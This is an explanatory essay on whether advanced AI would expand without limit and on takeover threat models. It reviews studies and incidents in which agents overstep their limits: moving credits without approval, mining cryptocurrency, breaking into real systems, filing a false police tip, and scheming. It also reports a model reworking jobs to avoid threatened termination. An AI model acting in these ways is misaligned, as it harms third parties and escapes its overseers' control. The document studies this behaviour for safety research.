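An impatient agent that discounts the future at 1% a year could still spread through much of the galaxy in short hops. A star that a probe can reach and put to use within a century keeps about 37% of its value, which is easily enough to justify sending the probe. Machines that have settled there can make the same calculation about the next star, so the agent never has to wait long for a return. Crossing to another galaxy would be much harder to justify. Light from Andromeda takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, and a gain that far off keeps only e^(−25,000) of its value.

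An AI that discounts the future may still have reason to expand, but mainly for the resources it would reach early. Suppose the resources reached each year increase with the square of the time since launch, as they would in an evenly filled sphere. At a discount rate of 1% a year, about 99.7% of their total discounted value comes from the first thousand years. The AI would reach nearly all of the cosmic endowment over the billions of years after that, but those resources add almost nothing to the value of launching.

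### Training machines to want less

An agent can be patient and still have modest goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent that always maximizes its utility might have a utility function that is easy to satiate. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether they could train AI systems to have goals like this.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar or hour of computing is worth less to them than the last. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill suggest the formula *u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars. Its utility is 0 with no money and never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes.

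The formula is meant to make rebellion unattractive. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe if it rebels and a 51% chance of getting paid if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, because it values the whole universe only slightly more than $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, people could instead pay it about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the promise.

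This may help to prevent a takeover, but it would do much less to prevent expansion afterwards. An AI with this formula and $1,000 has all but 0.005% of the utility it could ever get, yet Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that it still prefers more to less. Each further $69 halves the remaining gap, just as each unit of checking halved the paperclip agent's chance of error. The AI therefore takes everything unless each unit also has a small drawback, in which case it soon stops. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that diminishing value would stop an AI from using up the world's resources to check a finished task, but this would work only if the AI also counted something about using those resources as a drawback.

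Thornley and MacAskill accept that their deals would fail with an AI that was almost certain of winning. They hope to strike deals with weaker systems, which could then help people to align the stronger ones. They doubt that a clever AI would reason its way out of such odd preferences, because an AI with these preferences satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and nobody could exploit it with the usual sequences of losing bets.

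Nobody can safely test training for caution by giving an AI a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then gave it gambles with astronomically high stakes. The untrained model picked a safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time. The best training methods raised this to about 70%, and adjusting the model's internal activity without retraining it raised it to 39%. The caution carried over, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude in the size of the stakes.

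*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a way to train a model to be similarly cautious using a written description of the desired character, without labelled examples. The aim is for the model to be reasonably cautious, choosing a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that training can affect how a model treats enormous quantities it was not trained on. But 70% would be a poor safety record for a machine that needs to launch only one successful probe, and Zhang and colleagues say the method is not yet a reliable failsafe.

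Another proposal is to satisfy AI systems' preferences when doing so takes few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares such preferences to hunger. Almost anyone will steal food if there is no other way to eat, so stable societies try to ensure that people can eat without stealing. Similarly, if an AI mainly wanted high scores for its work, developers could give it high scores as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control.

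The proposal's author does not expect it to work on AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity. Satisfying only some of an AI's preferences can also be dangerous. If 90% of its motivation comes from desires that take few resources to satisfy and 10% from a desire for power, then satisfying the first group leaves it motivated almost entirely by the desire for power. It may also be hard to find out what an AI wants. When the author offered Claude 4.6 Opus, an Anthropic model, a choice of rewards, it reluctantly picked a charitable donation in one trial and refused to choose in the other. The author made the donation anyway.

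### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan it considers good enough, while a maximizer looks for the best one. Suppose a satisficer wants at least a 99.9% chance that it has made 32 good paperclips. The agent described earlier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of error when it finished its clips, so a satisficer in the same position could stop without checking anything.

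However, a plan to fill the galaxy with inspection equipment would also give at least a 99.9% chance of success. This plan meets the satisficer's standard, so what the satisficer does depends on how it chooses among all the plans that meet it.

Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, because that would be good enough too. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares imagine a person who hates work and can create a tireless servant. For someone that lazy, creating the servant may be the most attractive plan. Yudkowsky also thinks that a goal with limits on space, time and effort is more complicated than one without them, so training will tend to produce at least some unlimited goals.

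The objection shows that a satisficer could build a maximizer, but not that it probably would. A hungry person could found a multinational food company to get a sandwich, but almost nobody does, because there are easier ways. The risk is greater when a task is so hard that every promising plan involves building a powerful assistant. Yudkowsky and Soares have tasks like this in mind, such as curing cancer. They predict that training an AI to avoid excessive effort would produce "something like a surface patch", which would not last in an AI capable of finding a cure. They base this prediction on their view of how planning works, and cite no experiment in which such training failed.

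A quantilizer is an agent designed to limit how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. It starts from a reference set of actions, such as those a careful human worker might take, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top 1%. This makes it at most 100 times as likely as the human worker to take any particular action. If a worker would start a galaxy-wide expansion once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in ten million.

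That is reassuring for one decision, but much less so for a machine that makes millions of them. If every decision carries the maximum risk, the chance that the machine has started an expansion after ten million decisions is about 63%. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a modern neural network. In a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, one of the researchers behind *Risk-Averse AIs* said that how to train one is an open problem.

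### Helpers that an AI could not control

If an AI builds a powerful assistant, the assistant may turn on it. The economist Joshua Gans bases an argument for optimism on this possibility in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The paper describes an economy in which stronger agents take whatever they want from weaker ones. An AI stronger than everyone else ends up with everything in this economy, unless it reaches a point where more is no use to it, in which case something is left for others.

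Gans then asks how an AI would become so strong. A paperclip AI begins with no power, and Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialize in particular tasks. It could switch on a research AI to find ways to make paperclips from more kinds of material. To gain power, it would have to switch on an AI that specializes in gaining power. That AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources, so the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. Because the paperclip AI foresees this, it never switches the specialist on. Instead, it gets whatever it needs by trade, which leaves people no worse off.

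Gans considers whether the paperclip AI might avoid the problem by giving the specialist a better goal, such as handing over whatever it acquires. He replies that the specialist could never be sure its work was finished, so it would withhold some resources and keep gathering power. He takes more seriously the possibility that an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. He doesn't settle whether this is possible, but accepts that the danger would return if it is.

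An AI could avoid the control problem more simply by copying itself. An exact copy of a paperclip AI also has the goal of making paperclips, so the original loses nothing if the copy becomes more powerful, unless its goal depends on who makes them. People who build AI can't do this because they have no way to copy their own goals into a machine. Their decision to build it anyway also shows that an agent can foresee a control problem and still go ahead.

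Gans's argument is mainly about how an AI would gain power, so it has less force once an AI has taken over. It still gives a singleton a reason to be careful about sending probes. A probe that settled a distant star could gather more resources than the singleton has at home, and the singleton would learn of any change in the probe's goals only years later. A singleton unsure whether its probes would keep its goals might send none, or limit how often they could copy themselves.

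### Wireheading

An agent might also stop growing because of wireheading, which means tampering with its own reward or goal so that it counts as satisfied without changing the world. Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that every superintelligence that people design will eventually do this.

Menezes illustrates the argument with a sliding puzzle, in which an AI has to put eight numbered tiles in order. It scores 100 points for solving the puzzle and loses a point for each step, so a two-step solution scores 98. If the AI can also change its scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score however the tiles are arranged. No solution can beat that, so the AI changes the rule and abandons the puzzle. Menezes thinks that designers could not prevent this, because a superintelligence would by definition find ways around any protection they could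 invent.

The argument assumes that the AI judges the change by the new rule. If it judges by the rule it has now, changing the rule uses up a step and leaves the tiles out of order, for a score of −1. Solving the puzzle scores 98, so the AI keeps its current rule. For the same reason, Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to protect their goals. An AI has a reason to wirehead if it wants a high score, but not if it wants the tiles in order. Training might produce either kind.

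Not every wireheaded machine would be harmless, either. Menezes's AI becomes inert because its new score is the same whatever happens, so it has no reason to act, even to protect itself. A machine that wanted its reward to stay high forever would be like the AI that wants to keep a car red. It might want guards, spare parts and a power supply that would outlast the Sun.

Menezes allows one exception. A superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it learns to change its own goal, and the systems this process produced would act to persist. He argues that protecting the goal more strongly makes this more likely, because it gives the AI more time to start such a process. Similarly, a machine that wireheads a thousand years after launching its first probe may leave behind many probes that have not wireheaded.

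### Whether a machine would spare the Earth

A machine with an unlimited goal might still leave people a small share of what it could take. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost none of that output.

Yudkowsky replies that having plenty is not a reason to give any of it away. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he will not do it unless he wants to. Similarly, a machine would leave the gap only if it had a goal that required it.

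Yudkowsky thinks trade would not save people either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this result depends on both continuing to exist. It doesn't show that the less productive country's labour is worth more than its land. Similarly, feeding horses was not always profitable once cars had replaced them.

Soares gives further reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. A machine indifferent to life could burn plants and animals for fuel so that it could leave for other galaxies slightly sooner and reach a few that would otherwise have receded out of range. It might also see people as a threat, because they had built one superintelligence and could build another.

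In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the machine's resources, mostly because of delay, which he guessed would be closer to a month than a year. Because this share is so small, he argued, even a very slight preference for or against people's survival would determine whether the machine spared them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people readily spend more than that on protecting animals they will never see. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed and added that a machine could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using many more resources than it would need to keep that person alive.

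This is consistent with what Yudkowsky says about Arnault, because Yudkowsky is describing a machine that doesn't care about people at all. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he agreed that a machine would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity. But he thinks making a machine care slightly is as hard as making it care completely. He compares such a machine to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 occasionally, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

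The comparison works only if designers must build care for people into an AI completely and deliberately. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and thinks there are many ways it might come to care a little about the civilization that made it. Soares accepts that an AI may care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI which acts kindly 95% of the time need not be 95% kind. So the dispute is more about whether an AI would care about the people who are actually alive than about how much it would care.

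In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, might reward it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Allowing for other dangers, including deaths during the takeover, he estimates that about half of all people would die and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader who accepted the form of the argument put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%.

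Greenblatt's conditions for failure are more useful than his percentages. A slight motive might not be enough if several AIs were racing to expand and none could risk waiting. It might also fail if the AI were impatient, meaning that it valued later gains less than earlier ones. A patient AI that waits a month loses less than a billionth of what it will eventually acquire. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, it loses about one part in 1,200, which is nearly a million times as much. The impatience that would keep an AI from crossing to other galaxies could therefore make it less willing to slow down for the people on Earth.

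An AI that spared the Earth would still take almost everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which people live well on a tiny share of the resources in some four billion reachable galaxies, while AI systems control the rest. It suggests that training on human writing might make AI systems care about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would save the octopuses from extinction if doing so were easy and safe, but they wouldn't give them the galaxy.

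A machine with a limited goal might still destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that needed only a few solar systems would mine the Earth first, because it would start there. It could get everything it wanted without killing anyone, but if it didn't care about people, it would have no reason to make the effort to spare them.

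## Whether present AI systems take more than they need

Companies use language models as agents that run commands, use websites and work through long tasks with little supervision. These agents often have chances to take computing power, money or access that nobody gave them. If resources help with almost any goal, the agents might already show some signs of seeking them.

### What would count as evidence

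Suppose an agent has to keep an online service running and is 500 credits short. If it takes 500 credits from another team's budget without permission, it has broken a rule to finish its job. If it takes 5,000, it has also taken more than it needed. It begins to resemble the machines in Bostrom's scenario only if it keeps collecting credits once the service is safe. Breaking a rule to finish a job can do serious harm, but the agent no longer has that reason to break it once the job is done.

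The amount an agent takes can be misleading, because an agent that isn't sure how much it will need may take a reserve, as a careful hiker packs extra water. What it does with the surplus afterwards is more revealing.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between liking power and using it as a means to an end. It tests for the first by giving a model multiple-choice questions about power with no task to complete, and for the second by making the model an agent with a job to do. The theoretical case for resource-seeking requires only the second, because it rests on power being useful, not on machines enjoying it.

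Many tests score what a model writes. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced one of the best known, InstrumentalEval, which has six groups of tasks based on the classic instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses it to study OLMo-3, an open model, at successive points in its training. Another AI model scores each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting it as instrumental. The result therefore depends on the judge, and the researchers also measure how often two judges agree. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a response counts even if it only proposes or endorses something like avoiding shutdown. Such scores are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had working tools.

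### Tests with working tools

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in charge of a Linux computer in a sealed-off test environment. Each run consisted of ten maintenance jobs in one long conversation, for a total of 2,800 jobs across all models. The researchers defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". For example, a model asked to create an account that could only read log files would be power-seeking if it also gave itself full control of the machine.

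An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction, rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resource acquisition averaged 0.87% before correction. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge caught it every time, so the low rates aren't due to the judge missing blatant cases. It could still have missed subtle ones, because the reviewers checked only some of the unflagged jobs and assumed the rest were clean.

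Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is the highest but also the least convincing. The model often finished a job and started the next one in the queue before anyone had assigned it, guessing what to do from the job's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination. Their scores are also not entirely consistent, since GPT-5-mini scored 3.7% for resource acquisition but only 0.8% for power-seeking overall, which is supposed to include resource acquisition.

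Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to continuing after its work was done. In some runs, the researchers warned that they would terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Opus would finish a job, check its pass rate, and go back to repair earlier jobs if the rate was too low. In a sense it was trying to survive by doing more of the work it had been given. It was open about this and never gave itself extra permissions.

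*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a computing job under an account with higher priority than its own. Each model attempted each of the eight versions of a task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

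The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Zero cases in 168 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%, and an agent with that rate would take the shortcut many times over thousands of tasks.

The differences between versions are more informative than the total. Each version had 210 runs, and the reported differences give these counts:

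| Version of the task | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 1 |

The last row is the closest these experiments come to a direct test of greed. An agent that valued credits or access for their own sake would have had good reason to take them when the rules allowed it, and the models almost never did. They took far more when nothing else would finish the job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found that the shortcut served the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official procedure first. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it transferred 500 credits. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall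 and left the job unfinished.

These results are good evidence of rule-breaking but weaker evidence of hoarding, because the scoring records whether a model took the shortcut, not whether it took more than the task needed. Most of the tasks also gave a model little to hoard. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. Only one of those involved money, and the other two involved overriding a maintenance stop and keeping a computer from being switched off.

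*FORTIS* (2026) is less reassuring. It gave agents several tools that could each do a job and tested whether they chose the one with the least access. Across model families and subject areas, agents tended to choose more access than the job required, which the paper calls "a structural tendency in current frontier models". This can be consistent with the low rates in *SysAdmin*, because choosing too broad a tool from those offered is different from seeking access that nobody offered. An agent may have no plan to use the extra access. Still, an agent with this habit would usually hold more access than its work required, which would matter if it later found a use for it.

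### Cases from training and use

Laboratories have also found behaviour they were not looking for. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case involving ROME, a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The researchers learned of the problem when a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected an intruder or a configuration mistake, but when they matched the times of the alerts to the agent's activity, they found that it had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer.

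No prompt had asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it. ROME therefore meets the first half of the test for taking more than is needed, and much more clearly than the models in *SysAdmin* do. It is unclear whether ROME meets the second half. The researchers do not report how often the mining happened, whether the agent gained any coins, or whether it tried to use them. They call the behaviour one of several "instrumental side effects" of training but do not identify a goal that it served.

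Another possible explanation is that an agent that tries out many commands may sometimes reproduce things people do on servers, such as mining cryptocurrency. If the mining had helped the agent earn reward, training should have made it more common. The researchers say the firewall violations recurred "intermittently with no clear temporal pattern", which doesn't suggest that the behavior was becoming more common but doesn't rule it out.

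Anthropic's cases from 2026 are better documented, and it is usually clear what the model was trying to do. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

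In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for something it needed for its next step. When that failed, it found a free alternative. This is the kind of resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, with money as a means to an unrelated end. It is also quite unlike hoarding, because the model looked for money when the task seemed to require it and then continued without it. Anthropic found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task" in any of the incidents.

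Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that hoarded resources inside a closed test. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to its motives. Anthropic at first accepted that its models had attacked real systems because they thought the internet was simulated, but later concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

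Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, this time with internet access deliberately left on. Mythos 5's task was again to retrieve a piece of data. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

Less serious cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, one of which is accessing data that should have required a fee or a token. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In the case behind the headline, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed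 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, and it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Filing the tip was reckless, but the model gained nothing from it that it could keep.

When Anthropic rebuilt the security exercise as a simulation, newer models overstepped less often than Mythos 5, which took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but it is hard to interpret because they took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. The exercise also measures how far a model will go to finish a task, not whether it would seek anything afterwards.

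### A general tendency or a response to the task

These results don't establish a general drive for resources, but they could be the first signs of one. Models from several companies have taken things they were not supposed to take, and ROME did so without any apparent reason in its task. This behavior also seems to be more common in harder work. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, although hallucination may explain part of the difference.

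Most of the evidence fits better with behaviour that depends on the task and the instructions. Models rarely took a shortcut that didn't help with the task, and small changes in wording had large effects. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues again blocked the official procedure, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy cut this to four, so any drive behind the behaviour would have to be weak.

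The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Omohundro's "drives" are conclusions an agent reaches about what would serve its goals, rather than cravings. An agent that takes money only when its task requires it behaves as the theory predicts, and it stops because the task has an end. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents treat resources as means, at least some of the time, but they provide much weaker evidence about how many resources an agent would want if its task never ended.

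### Goals that outlast the test

*SchemeArena* (2026) varied the conditions under which agents scheme, meaning that they work against the people in charge while hiding it. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the agent's instructions raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four models, and putting the agent under pressure as well added little. The models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by the standards of late 2026, and scheming isn't the same as gathering resources. But the goal itself seems to change how an agent behaves, so it is risky to extrapolate from short tasks to long-term goals.

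A goal in a prompt also lasts only as long as the run. The workplace tasks were short, and even a 34-hour security exercise had a definite end. A machine that pursued a goal for centuries would have time to do everything that served the goal and took few resources. It would then have to decide whether the options that took more were worthwhile, a decision none of these agents faced.

The absence of an overseer is just as hard to simulate. In *SysAdmin*, warning the models that people would review their work for shortcuts barely changed the rate of power-seeking, which was 2.14% with the warning and 2.00% without it. The totals in *Instrumental Choices* imply six shortcuts in 210 runs when the models were observed and four when they were not. Perhaps the models behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, or perhaps they assume that someone always is. GLM-5.1 expected people to sort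 things out even as it broke the rule, writing that the finance department would reconcile its transfer later.

After a takeover, no institution or policy would forbid an AI from taking more resources, such as an asteroid. The versions of the workplace tasks that allowed the shortcut are the closest match to that situation. In those versions, models took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was not. Ten models and seven short tasks are too few to show that a future AI would behave the same way. If it did, its expansion would depend on whether more resources would still help it achieve its goal.

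## Intelligence that keeps improving itself

The agents in those tests took what their tasks required and then usually stopped. But some writers expect endless expansion regardless of the task. They think intelligence will keep growing once it can improve itself, and that it will eventually need more matter to do so.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could improve on its builders' work, including itself, and the improved machine could do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

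Good's reasoning does not establish how large each improvement would be. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale, its first redesign adds 50 points, the next adds 25, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine would keep improving forever without reaching 200.

Other assumptions lead to the opposite result. The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so the speed would be infinite by then. Hutter accepts that infinite speed is probably physically impossible, but points out that computers could improve enormously before reaching any physical limit.

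Good also showed only that a machine could design a better one. The machine might choose not to, either because it has no use for a successor or because, like the paperclip AI in Gans's model, it would risk losing control to one.

### Dick's Intelligence Principle

The historian of science Steven Dick (2003) proposed the Intelligence Principle in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. According to this principle, cultures change mainly because their members try to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence, so "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Societies seek knowledge because it gives them an advantage, and a larger brain helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids. Dick thinks a society that passed up a chance to become more intelligent would endanger itself.

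He applies this to civilizations throughout the universe. If biological civilizations give way to machines within about a thousand years of inventing computers, and civilizations can last a billion years, only about one in a million will be biological at any given time.

Dick admits that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating from current trends. His own account of human history also fits the principle rather badly. He says the human brain's capacity has not changed in 100,000 years, so farming, writing and space travel came from people learning more without becoming more intelligent. Hutter adds that more intelligent people now tend to have fewer children, and that bacteria survive and replicate very successfully without much intelligence.

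The danger Dick describes also comes from rivals. A machine with no rivals on Earth could stop improving without being overtaken, unless it expected to meet aliens. Even if it kept improving, we could not infer from Dick's principle whether it would spread. He expects such machines to value knowledge, and a machine could learn a great deal about a star without dismantling it.

### Moravec's cities

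In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) connects intelligence to expansion more directly. People are poorly suited to living in space, so robots settle it. At first they grow by taking over unused matter, but as their territory expands, a shrinking share of it is frontier. If the territory is a sphere and only its outermost light-year is undeveloped, the undeveloped share of its volume falls from 27% at a radius of 10 light-years to 0.3% at 1,000 light-years.

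Most robots then live far from the frontier, surrounded by neighbours. To compete, they have to make better use of the matter they already have by turning it into smaller, faster and more efficient computers. Eventually all activity in the settled universe is part of some useful computation.

Moravec estimates how many minds this could support. He thinks 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to encode a human brain, and allows a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings. A person therefore takes up 10¹⁸ bits, and a city of a million people takes up 10²⁴. The solar system contains about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, it could hold 10⁵⁴ bits, or 10³⁰ cities. The same method gives figures for other regions, here with the Earth added:

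| Region | Atoms | Bits, at 100 atoms each | Cities of a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| The solar system | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁵⁴ | 10³⁰ |
| The galaxy | 10⁶⁷ | 10⁶⁵ | 10⁴¹ |
| The visible universe | 10⁷⁸ | 10⁷⁶ | 10⁵² |

Moravec estimates 10⁵¹ cities for the visible universe, but his figures multiply to 10⁵². The estimates cover only storage, and a running city would also need energy and a way to shed heat. Nearly all of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, so building 10³⁰ cities would require taking the Sun apart.

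These figures make expansion look less urgent than it does in Moravec's story. The Earth alone could store a hundred cities for every star in the visible universe. Moravec also cites a calculation that the mass and volume of a hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte. Going from one bit per hundred atoms to a megabyte per atom would increase storage almost a billionfold, as much as acquiring that many more solar systems. Nobody knows how to build such a memory, but a civilization that wanted more room for its minds could spend a very long time trying before it needed another star.

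Moravec's robots expand at first because they compete for territory. His later essay *The Senses Have No Future* (1997) describes a "boundless land rush" at the frontier, while robots behind it try to take their neighbours' space by force, threats or persuasion. The more powerful minds almost always win. Their improvements eventually spread faster than the robots at the frontier, and the whole region becomes a "bubble of Mind" that grows at nearly the speed of light. It absorbs the Earth but preserves everything of interest there as a simulation.

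In both essays, robots become more intelligent because they have rivals. A single machine that owned the whole solar system would have no rivals, so it would lack this reason to improve.

### Kurzweil's 300 years

Kurzweil arrives at a similar future by extending a trend. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each building on the one before. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe, which "wakes up". *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps this scheme, including a sixth epoch in which intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, but most of the book is about the next few decades.

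The epochs organize the past but don't show that the last one has to happen. Hutter warns that Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating progress may depend on which events he chose to include.

Kurzweil put numbers on the sixth epoch in *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2002 talk on the website Edge. He said computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold every decade, a rate that would multiply it by 10⁹⁰ in 300 years. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, so Kurzweil concluded that intelligence could saturate the universe within that time.

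Kurzweil expected computers to come close to using up the matter and energy in and around the solar system within 200 years. This is roughly consistent with Moravec's figure of 10⁵⁴ bits, which storage starting from a single bit would reach in 180 years if it grew a thousandfold per decade.

The rest of the universe is too far away. Even at the speed of light, a probe would get only 300 light-years from Earth in 300 years. A sphere of that radius contains a few hundred thousand stars, out of roughly 100 billion in the galaxy. The sphere's volume also grows much more slowly than Kurzweil's trend. Between the 300th and 310th years, it would increase by about 10%, whereas the trend requires it to increase a thousandfold.

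Kurzweil acknowledged that saturating the universe so quickly would require a way around the speed of light, perhaps through wormholes, and called this a conjecture. He was confident that sufficiently intelligent beings would find a shortcut if one existed. But if none exists, greater intelligence won't help, and the exponential growth ends soon after computers have used up the nearby matter.

Kurzweil also did not treat expansion as inevitable. He said our very intelligent successors would be able to "decide whether we want to continue expanding".

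### What more intelligence would be for

Whether AI systems would keep improving themselves depends partly on what they could do with more intelligence. Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek cognitive improvements that don't help with its goals. He describes a special case in which cognitive improvement is extremely valuable, but it requires the agent to have a fairly unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

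An AI that has taken over the Earth has already won that race. If its goal is unbounded, it may still want to be more intelligent, but only to use its resources better. Suppose it turns matter into paperclips and wastes only 1% of the matter. A perfect design would give it about 1% more paperclips, while a second solar system of the same size would give it 100% more. Such an AI would keep expanding long after it had run out of reasons to become more intelligent.

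Hutter doubts that intelligence can provide a goal by itself. He considers several things a superintelligence might do, including copying itself, understanding the universe and turning matter into computers, and concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to some goal. People might give the first machines many different goals. But if those machines built others and competed for computing power, the ones that wanted more of it would tend to get more. Eventually nearly all would want as much as possible and would use up whatever was available.

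Hutter expects endless demand for resources where there are many agents. He makes an exception for a world with only one agent, or a society so tightly controlled that it acts as one. Such a world might be quite different and more peaceful. Bostrom, for different reasons, is most confident of endless demand where there is only one agent. Hutter's reason does not apply to a singleton unless it lets its copies compete.

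An AI might also want intelligence for its own sake. That goal would be unbounded if intelligence had no upper limit, but none of these writers shows that machines are likely to have it.

### Limits to self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines a simple model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In this model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve:

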